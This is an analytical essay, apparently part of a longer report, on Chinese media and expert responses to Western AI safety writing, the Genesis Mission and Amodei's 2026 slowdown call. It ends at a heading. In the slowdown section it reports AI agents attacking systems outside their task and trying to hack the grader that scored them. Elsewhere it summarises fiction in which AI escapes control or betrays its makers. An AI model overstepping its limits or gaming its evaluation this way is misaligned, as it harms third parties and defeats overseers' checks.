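Far more people in China have probably encountered these ideas through technology media than through academic journals. The best study of that coverage is *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026). Calvin Duff is a British diplomat who trained in written Chinese for a posting to Hong Kong. During a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, he collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western texts and recorded how each source treated them.

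Three of the texts were *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Adolescence of Technology*. The fourth was "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It gives a month-by-month account of a race to superintelligence between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The AI kills everyone in one of the scenario's two endings.

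| Text | Chinese sources | Estimated readership | Sources that mention US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported separately |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported separately |
| "AI 2027" (April 2025) | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |

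View counts are only a rough measure of readership. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads about "AI 2027" had nearly 200,000 views and threads about Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000. Duff rated the AI accounts on WeChat, a messaging and publishing app, as the best sources, especially AI Era and Synced, which each have millions of followers. Large financial outlets such as Sina Finance and Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) covered all four texts.

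There was little state-affiliated coverage. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site, covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Duff found no other examples in his sample. *Situational Awareness* drew a second wave of attention about a year after publication because of the returns of Aschenbrenner's investment fund. Some of the 13 sources that covered the essay were therefore probably more interested in how he had made his money than in his plan for Washington.

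According to Duff, 85% of the 61 sources (about 52) took no position on what they described. AI Era published its summary of *The Adolescence of Technology* the day after the essay appeared. Its writers compared the power of AI to a sword of Damocles, relayed Amodei's fears in earnest and called him "gentle and elegant". Amodei is among the best-known American advocates of cutting off China's supply of chips, and writers who saw his fears as a pretext for doing so would be unlikely to describe him this way.

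Chinese media also responded well to American warnings about AI that didn't call for a race. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the risk of human extinction from AI, whose speakers included two leading Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. Several Chinese sites carried a commentary that stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements.

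Duff calls the overall pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", which is stronger than his own figure supports. An article that takes no position is not necessarily sympathetic, and an editor may repeat a prediction of doom because it attracts clicks. AI Era announced "AI 2027" with a headline about a doomsday timeline and humans reduced to NPCs, the background characters in a video game, but the article ended with critics who found the scenario unscientific.

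### The missing passages on China

All four texts discuss US-China competition at length, but only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it, almost always in passing. If each source covered one text, Duff's percentages imply that around half of the 19 sources on *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* omitted it. Coverage of *Situational Awareness* that omits this competition also omits Aschenbrenner's stated reason for wanting a government program.

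Some of the cuts to Amodei's essay were light. One Chinese technology account summarized his section on the seizure of power in general terms, omitting that he ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest worry. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". Wall Street News ran a nearly complete translation but dropped the paragraph that singles out the party.

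The effect on readers varied. Wall Street News cut the insult but, Duff reports, left everything else in place. If so, its readers still saw Amodei's demand that the United States stop selling chips to China and his argument that this would buy time for safety, which gave them enough to call the argument self-serving. A reader who saw only a short summary that left out China would have learned only that an American executive was worried about a list of dangers.

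Chinese versions of "AI 2027" cut more. An earlier study, which Duff cites, examined nine Chinese items from the first days after the scenario's release in April 2025. The most prominent was the doomsday article by AI Era, which Sina Finance and The Paper also ran. Its timeline never mentions China. It jumps from early 2026 to late 2026, skipping the mid-2026 entry in which the Chinese government wakes up to AGI. A blogger on Tencent News kept that entry and joked that China had surely woken up ahead of schedule, but he left out DeepCent and the rivalry. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors, with Chinese subtitles. This left out the sections on the race with China and on AI that escapes control.

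Five of those nine items at least mentioned the race, a share close to Duff's 60%. But the fullest accounts had almost no readers. One appeared on a programmers' site with a title calling "AI 2027" a science fiction article, which may have helped protect its writer. It covered the theft of an American model and even Taiwan, and had 24 views after two weeks. Another, on a personal blog, discussed Chinese espionage and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers, but referred to China by a nickname, "East Big" (东大).

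### Who made the cuts

Duff thinks that individual writers and editors probably made the cuts, without instructions from the state. The earlier study also attributed most of the cuts to self-censorship, in which people avoid whatever might get their account closed or worse. The evidence supports this view. All four originals appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, including "AI 2027" with its scenes of a coup against the party. Different outlets cut different things, and some cut nothing. A directive from the propaganda authorities would usually produce more uniform cuts, and the authorities could more simply have blocked the websites.

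Duff suggests that editors may also have thought their audience cared more about technology than about geopolitics. That could explain why short summaries skip the race and why only six sources covered *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence. It cannot explain why Wall Street News translated nearly all of a 20,000-word essay but dropped a single paragraph, the one that names the party as a threat.

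The gap between 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay fits both explanations. The race is the plot of "AI 2027", so it is hard to leave out of a summary, whereas Amodei's essay still makes sense without China. A contest between fictional companies is also safer to describe than an argument that the ruling party could use AI to build a totalitarian state.

The AI Era article on "AI 2027" is harder to interpret, because The Paper belongs to the state. A nervous writer at AI Era may have cut the timeline before The Paper saw the article, or The Paper's editors or someone above them may have asked for the cut. Outsiders cannot tell from the published text which of these happened. The earlier study suggested watching instead for consistent blocking of foreign AGI forecasts, more uniform domestic commentary, or an official line on AGI, any of which would be a sign that Beijing had begun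 to treat AGI as a matter of national security. A year later, Duff still saw no coherent narrative from the state.

### What the figures can show

Duff's figures show that Chinese editors mostly passed on the American warnings about AI but left out the hostility toward China. This counts fairly strongly against a coordinated effort to present these texts as a trick. If the Chinese authorities had wanted to discredit the warnings, their best material would have been the passages where Amodei and Aschenbrenner both say plainly that the Chinese Communist Party must not develop advanced AI first.

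They are much weaker evidence that Chinese editors believed the Americans were sincere. The passages that would support the charge of pretext are also risky for a self-censoring editor to print, even to rebut them. An editor who privately thought Amodei was protecting his company's market could not easily make that case without repeating what Amodei wrote about the party. The charge might be rare in technology media because few people there believe it, or because making it properly requires quoting forbidden passages.

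The China Daily articles reported an American bid for dominance but no safety warnings, since the Commission had issued none, while the technology media reported the warnings, often without the bid for dominance. Readers who followed only one of these sources would not have had the material to connect the two halves of the charge.

About nine of Duff's 61 sources took a position, but he does not report which way they leaned. Even if all nine accused the Americans of bad faith, they would be only 15% of the coverage. Duff collected and classified the sources himself, and another reader might disagree about which ones are neutral and which are critical. Reclassifying a few articles would noticeably change the percentages because the samples are small, with only six articles on *Superintelligence Strategy*.

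The sources are not independent of one another either. Several early Chinese posts on "AI 2027" said it was 76 pages long, although it has 71, which suggests that their writers were copying one another. AI Era and Synced also supply articles to other sites. The sixty-one sources may therefore reflect the decisions of a smaller number of editors, and if AI Era cut a passage out of caution, that passage could be missing from several other sites too.

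Duff studied how the technology press covered long, readable forecasts by well-known people in the industry. He did not study coverage of the Commission's report, and a short recommendation from a body that Beijing considers hostile might have been received differently. He cites research by Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, which found that academics, journalists and company researchers in China interpret foreign debates and bring their ideas into regulation. It is therefore plausible that officials and lab employees absorb what AI Era publishes, but Duff did not measure the coverage's influence on policy or trace any decision to it.

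### Readers who put China back in

Chinese readers with good English could read the uncut originals, and many on Zhihu evidently did. A thread started on April 4, 2025, asking what people thought of "AI 2027", drew at least 36 answers. Users also mentioned Amodei and Aschenbrenner, and openly discussed the race, the chip controls and the forecast's treatment of China. Many objected to China being cast as the villain. One asked why former OpenAI employees should hate China when, by that user's figure, 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants.

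Some of these answers come closer to the pretext charge than anything in China Daily. A user named Hu Yiming placed the scenario within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" in circles around OpenAI, and criticized its hostility to China and its support for semiconductor restrictions. Two others suggested that the authors' real purpose might be to influence American policy.

The users disagreed about whether the danger was real. The two who suspected a political purpose also dismissed the scenario as half science fiction. Hu accepted that AI might advance quickly, but argued about how hard it would be to control and whether companies should develop it behind closed doors. Another user took the forecast more seriously than most because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well.

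## Chinese experts on the Genesis Mission and the atomic bomb comparison

On November 24, 2025, a year after the Commission's proposal, President Trump signed an executive order starting the Genesis Mission. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, opens by describing a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Some Chinese technology media took up the phrase and called the mission an AI Manhattan Project, though the order sets up something more modest than the crash program to reach AGI that this name suggests.

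### What the order does

The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the bomb program, must build an "American Science and Security Platform" to connect its supercomputers with robotic laboratories, companies' cloud services and decades of federal research data. Scientists would use the data to train large AI models for particular fields, and would build AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of the research on their own. The secretary of energy had 60 days to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors. He had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them.

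Unlike the 2024 recommendation, which is still on the USCC's *Recommendations* page, Trump's order does not mention AGI. It contains no multiyear contracts for AI companies and no priority rating for their chips or generators. One of its stated aims is "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and agents that automate semiconductor research could also speed up AI development. The mission is not a program to build AGI, though someone who expects AGI soon could see it as a step in that direction.

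The Genesis Mission also came without new money. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a legal analysis, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority, and that this one requires specific action only from the Department of Energy. They connect the mission to $150 million that Congress had already given the department, through September 2026, for "transformational artificial intelligence models". That is less than a tenth of what the bomb cost, even without adjusting for inflation, and about 0.02% of what four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026. The law that provides the money mentions "self-improving" models, which could alarm a suspicious reader, but the uses it lists are chip design and new energy technologies.

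The administration also used more than one comparison. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), released the same day, names the Apollo program as the inspiration. Apollo was a civilian program that the public could watch on television, whereas the Manhattan Project was a secret weapons program. Since the administration used both comparisons on one day, it was probably choosing whatever sounded large and urgent.

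### Chinese readings of the mission

Global Times's Chinese-language news story, *集结联邦科学资源，谋求人工智能优势，特朗普下令启动“创世纪任务”* (Ni, 2025), mentions neither the atomic bomb nor the Manhattan Project. In a subheading, Ni asks whether the mission is the Apollo program of American AI strategy. Ni reports that Washington wants to stay ahead in AI, but gives as much space to American complaints about unclear funding, rising electricity prices and favors for big technology companies. The first section of the order contains language that the newspaper could have used to portray the mission as a weapons program.

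The most senior Chinese specialist to address the comparison was Li Yan, who directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) calls the mission a major US effort "to solidify its dominance in AI". In Li's view, Washington had concluded that chip embargoes and the growth of its largest technology companies were not enough, and that it also needed AI for science. Li finds the plan sensible within its limits.

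Li spends most of the article arguing that the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. The wartime program was secret and had one goal, a weapon that would change the course of the war. Its physical and engineering problems were well defined, so concentrating money and talent in one place worked. Li argues that AI has no comparable endpoint. It improves through repeated work on data, algorithms and computing power, and becomes valuable as it spreads through the economy. Researchers, capital and open models also cross borders too freely for one country to keep it to itself. A central platform that tries to steer discovery would therefore miss much of what happens elsewhere. Li also doubts that Washington can carry out the plan, because the administration has cut research funding, the power grid is old, and agencies, universities and companies will not readily share their data.

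Li's argument works well against the Genesis Mission, which covers at least 20 problems in different sciences. It would not work as well against the Commission's 2024 recommendation, which named a single capability as its goal. There, Li would have to show that AI has no threshold like the one Aschenbrenner expects, the point at which AI can take over AI research. Li does not try to show this. Li also misreports the order in one place, claiming that Trump acknowledged in it that American science lags behind China's. The order does not mention China.

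Zhang Zhipeng (2025) reaches the same verdict for the opposite reason in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, published in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. Zhang sees the mission as a sign of American weakness. Zhang writes that the federal government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents in the 1940s, but has now gone from owner to "tenant" and waits in line to buy technology from companies. Zhang correctly counts six uses of the phrase "subject to available appropriations" in the order and concludes that nobody has guaranteed the money.

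The point about money is sound, but the one about ownership is overstated. Zhang reads a clause on "proprietary" data as requiring the energy secretary to obtain it from companies. In the order, "secure access" means protected access that the platform should provide to its users. The government also owns the laboratories, their supercomputers and what Trump calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. It is short of frontier AI models and depends on companies for those.

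Americans made similar criticisms. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the mission with the rebuilding of American science after 1945. Planners then had wartime urgency and could create new institutions, while the Genesis Mission has to reform old ones in peacetime with the resources they already have. Doubts about the comparison are therefore common among people who study science policy and do not require suspicion of American motives.

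Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, accepted the comparison, calling the mission "a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project" in *National Mobilization for the AI Era*. They base this on "policy intensity and organizational scale", but an order with no new funding is weak evidence of scale. Wang Yibo, one of the team, then wrote a longer article with Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, that cites the first analysis and presents the mission as part of a plan to use AI to expand American power (*从技术到权力*, Cai and Wang 2026). In their account, earlier presidents treated AI as a tool that could help the country, whereas Trump treats it as a form of power in itself, both the nation's and his own.

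The aim that Li, Xin's team and Cai and Wang identified is explicit in Trump's order, which ends its opening section with a promise to further "America's technological dominance and global strategic leadership".

### The Commission's 2025 report

The USCC published its next annual report, the *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), six days before Trump signed the order. The commissioners singled out ten of its 28 recommendations as the most important. Nine of the ten are public, and none of those repeats the proposal for an AGI program. The other is classified and deals with "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", so it could cover AGI.

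In the public part, quantum computing took the place AGI had held the year before. The commissioners asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, arguing that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy and gain a probably lasting advantage in intelligence. They wrote that they presume China is racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and is likely hiding its best work. In 2024, Helberg had stated as fact that China was racing to AGI. The commissioners were more candid in calling the quantum race a presumption, but they also used it as a reason to hurry.

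Their AI proposals concentrated on chips. They wanted tracking technology in advanced chips and an outright ban on export licenses that are now subject only to a presumption of denial. They also proposed moving from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, in which Chinese customers could use chips above a certain computing power only through the cloud, with identity checks. American officials could then cut off a customer doing military work, which is impossible once the chips are in a Chinese data center.

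Global Times' *USCC's Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025) appeared the next day. The English-language commentary accuses the Commission of "excessive securitization" and a "deep-rooted hegemonic mindset", and says Washington has turned technological leadership into a tool of containment. Its examples are chipmaking equipment, rare earths and trade with Southeast Asia. It does not discuss AI.

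Lü Benfu, a vice president of the China National Innovation and Development Strategy Research Society, took up the AI part in the paper's Chinese edition in December. His column, *在良性竞争中共同拓展AI边界* (2025), attacks the Commission for wanting to hold or widen the American lead in computing power. He says this position starts entirely from American supremacy (美国独霸) and ignores the duty to make AI serve humanity. He does not mention that the commissioners would let Chinese customers rent the chips, though a Chinese company might well consider renting from an American owner little better than an embargo.

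He mainly argues that the strategy will fail. He writes that Chinese models stayed among the world's best while the United States withheld its advanced processors, and that the contest now depends on combining chips, software, models and services, so no one can win by blocking just one of these. But he spends most of the column arguing for "healthy competition". He says the Americans push general capabilities, mostly with closed models, while Chinese developers learn from using AI in factories and public services, and that each side's results help the other. He expects AGI to need major breakthroughs over the next five to ten years. A success in one country would give the other confirmation, and a failure would give it a warning, so he wants the two governments to keep talking and to build shared guardrails.

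Lü therefore thinks the risks are real, but he also wants China to become one of the countries that define AI technology and standards, partly through work on safety and ethics. An American critic could accuse him of using safety to gain influence, and would have about as much evidence as people usually have when they call safety concerns a pretext.

Global Times had already published a translation of an article by James Palmer in the American magazine Foreign Policy in September 2025. The article, titled *美对华鹰派为何热衷谈AI* (2025) in Chinese, begins with Senator Elissa Slotkin's call for an AI program like the Manhattan Project. Palmer argues that China hawks like to talk about AI because it is the one major field where the United States is slightly ahead. The country is behind in solar power, batteries and electric cars, he says, and catching up would take huge sums and a political agreement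 that hardly exists. He argues that talking about AI lets politicians sound tough without discussing weak American factories or the White House's own attacks on research.

Palmer's explanation resembles the pretext charge, since he also looks for the real reason behind what Americans say about AI. But he is explaining why hawks talk about a race, and he does not ask whether people who warn that AI could escape human control believe it. In the Chinese text, an editor apparently added the word "American" in brackets before the list of overhyped language models, which exempts Chinese models from the complaint.

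### Su and Jia on nuclear technology and AI

Several months before the Genesis Mission, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who teach international and public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published the most thorough Chinese argument about the bomb comparison. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear technology analogy", Su and Jia 2025) sets out to explain why people keep comparing AI with nuclear technology and what harm this does.

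Su and Jia start with the reasons for the comparison. Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, could cause a catastrophe, and arrived when two great powers were at odds. They see the comparison as resting on an old theory of international relations, which holds that a country rises by mastering the leading technology of its time before others do, as Britain did with steam-powered textiles and Germany with chemicals. Su and Jia object that getting a technology first may matter less than spreading it widely. Electricity, for example, took about 50 years to raise productivity noticeably. They then compare nuclear technology and AI in a three-row table, translated here into English.

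| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Concentrated development, with a limited range of uses | Depends on open source and loosely organized developers, so it spreads more easily |
| Risk | Clear; the problem is "information asymmetry" | Scattered and uncertain; the problem is "common ignorance" |
| Control | A central authority with strong powers | A mix of overlapping institutions, with large differences between countries |

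The middle row is the most important to the argument. A nuclear inspector knows what the danger is, such as enriched uranium in the wrong hands, and has to find out where it is. With AI, according to Su and Jia, no one can tell in advance what the danger will be or where it will appear.

Su and Jia call the first mistake the "disruptive technology" error, which is to class AI with nuclear weapons because each stands out from the other technologies of its day. They reply that two technologies can both be exceptional without having anything else in common. They also argue that the comparison reinforces itself. Once people hear often enough that AI is like the bomb, they accept that it will overturn the international order, and governments spend heavily on it with money that might have gone to the next important technology.

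They call the second mistake the "Cold War" error. The United States and the Soviet Union barely traded with each other and competed for control of the world, while the United States and China depend on each other's supply chains, and many other countries and companies have a say in AI. Nuclear nonproliferation agreements also followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and relied on control of scarce materials such as uranium and plutonium. AI, they write, has had no such crisis and relies instead on algorithms, data and computing power.

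Computing power is harder to dismiss than Su and Jia suggest. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, the factories are enormous, and a leading model needs huge numbers of chips. Chips therefore resemble uranium more than algorithms do. Su and Jia cite DeepSeek as proof that a technology blockade is useless, but Chan told Congress that export controls are one reason Chinese labs cannot build at American scale. Su and Jia also recommend controlling the components that allow AI to spread instead of its final uses, which is roughly what controls on chips and uranium do.

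### How the comparison turns AI into a security matter

The concept of securitisation behind Global Times' complaint about the Commission comes from scholars of the Copenhagen School, who developed it in the 1990s. In their theory, a government can take exceptional measures only after someone calls an issue a threat and an audience accepts the claim. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real and whether or not the speaker believes in it.

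Su and Jia apply the idea to openness. They argue that work on technologies governments consider vital to national security tends to move into secret programs with few participants, as happened with the bomb. If governments put AI in that category, publishing a model looks like handing it to an enemy, so they close off models, chips and research contacts. The technology then loses many outside developers who would have improved it. The excluded country speeds up work on its own replacements, and commercial competition becomes more like an arms race. Their example is a US framework of January 2025 that barred China, Russia and North Korea from advanced chips and from the weights, or internal settings, of the strongest closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, about when their article came out, but the older chip controls on China remained.

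The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", which makes the subject harder to discuss in Chinese. A sentence about the 安全 of AI may concern either a rival's army or a model that escapes its developers' control. When Su and Jia call for AI to be "de-securitised" (去安全化), they mostly mean that people should stop treating it as a weapon in a contest between great powers. But they also want scholars to calm the public, and they advise against focusing the discussion on superintelligence or doomsday.

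Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, would reduce the rivalry over AI but not the fear of it, whereas Su and Jia would reduce both. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Xiao also warns against "excessive securitisation of technology", but treats AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons as serious threats to China and the United States. Xiao objects to treating every advance as a gain for one side and a loss for the other, because this makes it politically difficult to cooperate on those threats.

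### Safety advocates who want nuclear-style controls

Su and Jia open their article with people who want to slow the spread of dangerous AI, not with the Commission or advocates of an American Manhattan Project. They name the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who favors limits on the open release of the most powerful models because misuse could be disastrous. They also name Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who recommended lessons from nuclear arms control, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who in July 2023 called for an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They write that Guterres drew on Kissinger and Allison, but the article they cite appeared in October 2023, three months after he spoke.

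Some Chinese experts expect nuclear-style controls on AI to do harm. Strict limits on access would keep poorer countries from using AI and slow its improvement. The limits could also set off a rush to build AI, because countries without advanced AI would think of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. A government that expects a similar rule for AI has a reason to build as much as it can before the rule takes effect. This objection applies to any proposal for a treaty after a period of American leadership, including Aschenbrenner's.

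The rest of their case against Bengio is weaker. They concede that a good analogy rests on deep similarities, not surface ones. Bengio relies on one similarity, that a technology powerful enough to cause a catastrophe becomes more dangerous as more people get hold of it. He could still be right if AI is easier to copy than a bomb, more useful and harder to inspect, and easy copying would add to his worry. Their "common ignorance" is also an awkward basis for reassurance, since people who cannot foresee a technology's dangers cannot know that the public is worrying too much.

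They also observe that opponents of regulation use the nuclear comparison to argue that a country that accepts limits on AI will lose the contest for power. The comparison can be used to support either a race or a treaty, so rejecting it does not amount to taking a position on either.

### Technical error, dominance and sincerity

Chinese criticism of these American plans can contain three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others. The first is that AI is unlike the atomic bomb, so a Manhattan Project is the wrong model. Li, Zhang, and Su and Jia argue this, while Xin and colleagues accept the likeness. The second is that Washington wants dominance. Li says this of the Genesis Mission, Cai and Wang of Trump's AI policy as a whole, and Lü of the Commission. The third, which the pretext charge requires, is that Americans who warn about the dangers of AI do not mean it. The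 first two claims could be true even if those warnings are sincere.

Su and Jia come closest to making the charge of insincerity. They distinguish people who believe in a historical comparison from people who choose one because it helps a policy they already want, and they think both kinds make comparisons about AI. Their example of the second kind is American hawks, who they think promote the Cold War comparison to rally voters and harden policy toward China. They do not put Bengio or Guterres in that group. They criticize warnings modeled on nuclear weapons for exaggerating the danger, not for being dishonest.

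Cai and Wang, by contrast, think Washington takes the dangers too lightly. They write that the Biden administration gave risk prevention the same weight as development, partly because it feared that uncontrolled AI would weaken the United States in its contest with authoritarian countries. They still describe the policy as real despite this strategic motive. They think that under Trump, the pursuit of power has pushed safety work aside and made accidents and misuse more likely.

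Cai and Wang also describe Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon in early 2026, when the company objected to the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and the Pentagon listed it as a supply chain risk. They attribute the company's stand to humanitarian concerns and its own principles. The dispute was about how armed forces use AI, not whether people could lose control of it. Still, the pretext charge fits Anthropic better than any other American company, and two Chinese scholars who are very critical of American power accepted its stated reasons.

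## Chinese reactions to the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay warning that people could lose control of AI and asking Washington to hold China back. The next day, Global Times wrote that his real purpose was to contain China. Amodei had also combined a warning with a demand for export controls in an essay in January. Most Chinese coverage of that essay left out the rivalry with China, but in September state media put it first.

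### What Amodei asked for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second is a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

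Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not ask for a halt. First, each company would give the evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argues that by 2026, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

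Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centers outside China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his forecast that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

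Yet he also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. According to Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), he wanted strict verification because China would gain an advantage if the United States held back and China did not. In a CBS interview the next day, he proposed a speed limit for all sides, saying that he did not know whether it was possible but that they should try.

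### How much of its lead the United States would give up

Several Chinese writers singled out a condition in Amodei's essay. He puts it mildly near the beginning, saying that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Accounts of the later passages are more precise about the condition but differ on how strict it is.

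The most detailed reaction is *三大巨头，紧急刹车* (2026) ("Three giants slam on the brakes"), a column by the finance account Gongfu Caijing (功夫财经). In its paraphrase of the American argument, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed down more. A country nine months ahead could therefore slow down by nine months and end up level. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times news report, cites Reuters as describing a stricter condition, under which any slowdown should preserve the American lead, so the United States could not give up any of it unless China slowed down too.

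The charge that the warnings are a pretext for protecting the lead is weaker against someone willing to give up the whole lead for safety than against someone who would give up none of it. Both versions may be accurate, because the column's limit applies to what democracies do among themselves, whereas Guancha reports protecting the lead of "the United States and its allies" as a condition for a global slowdown in the near term.

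Even the looser version leaves little time. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. If the United States used all of that lead, it would still fall three to 18 months short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from a wider lead or from China agreeing to slow down. Amodei asks for both, but the measures that widen the lead make China less likely to agree. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organization, described the problem from Beijing's side to the Associated Press: if the United States wants Chinese cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

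The Gongfu Caijing column restates Amodei's condition as "I can slow down, but first I have to leave you far behind". The paraphrase is unkind but fairly accurate. The writer still believes the danger is real, and calls the essay a howl of despair from people who understand AI better than anyone.

### What Chinese officials said

On September 14, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interest, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI for the good of all. He did not say what he thought Amodei was trying to achieve, or whether the fearmongering he objected to was about AI or about China. Xinhua's summary of the essay mentions Amodei's claim that a Chinese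 advantage would threaten American security but none of his reasons for fearing AI itself, which suggests that Guo meant China.

Guancha also quotes spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that China firmly opposes attempts to distort facts and smear the country. She said this on September 11, the day before the essay appeared, so she cannot have been replying to it.

Ministry spokespersons sometimes accuse Americans of hidden motives, as Lin Jian did in December 2024 over an American report on China's military. Neither Guo nor Mao made a similar accusation about warnings that AI could escape control. Guo may have held back because Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet on September 24 and the Associated Press expected them to discuss AI governance.

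The commerce ministry was harsher. That month, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". This official claim about American motives was a response to an accusation of theft, not to a warning about AI. Stan reports that the ministry also commented on Amodei's essay. Her headline attributes the phrase "Cold War script" to Beijing, but the Associated Press and The Straits Times both attribute it to a Global Times editorial.

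### The Global Times editorial

The Chinese text of the editorial, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (Global Times, 2026) ("Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"), appeared on September 13. Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's party committee, reposted it the same day. The editorial concedes that the essay looks like a rational statement about safety, but says that it hides many clauses aimed at containing China. It lists a ban on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and protection of model weights from theft.

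They then say outright that the calls are a pretext. In their view, the "true purpose" (真正目的) is to use technical barriers and control of the rules to hold back Chinese AI, preserve Washington's monopoly on frontier technology, and keep China out of global AI governance. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported the accusation to readers outside China, translating the phrase as "true agenda".

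The editorial is right that the measures are in the essay, but Amodei wrote openly that he wanted to slow China's progress. The claim that he wants to keep China out of AI governance is harder to defend, because his third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The editorial itself mentions that he wants to negotiate a joint slowdown after the gap has widened. A fairer complaint would have been that he wants China to join on poor terms.

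The writers also accept that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks, ethical problems and the possibility of losing control, which they call problems for all humanity. They argue that Amodei is using a real danger for a national purpose. A government can respond to that kind of pretext by asking for a different safety agreement, whereas it would have no reason to negotiate over an invented danger.

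"Tech right" is an odd label for Amodei, whose company had clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year. David Sacks, formerly Trump's lead official on AI, fits it much better, and he attacked the slowdown. According to Guancha, Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down by themselves if they thought their models were dangerous.

The editorial compares Amodei's plan with Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, who launched the partnership at the State Department, had defended the 2024 recommendation as a commissioner. The editorial does not mention this direct link to the Commission's proposal.

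### Commercial motives

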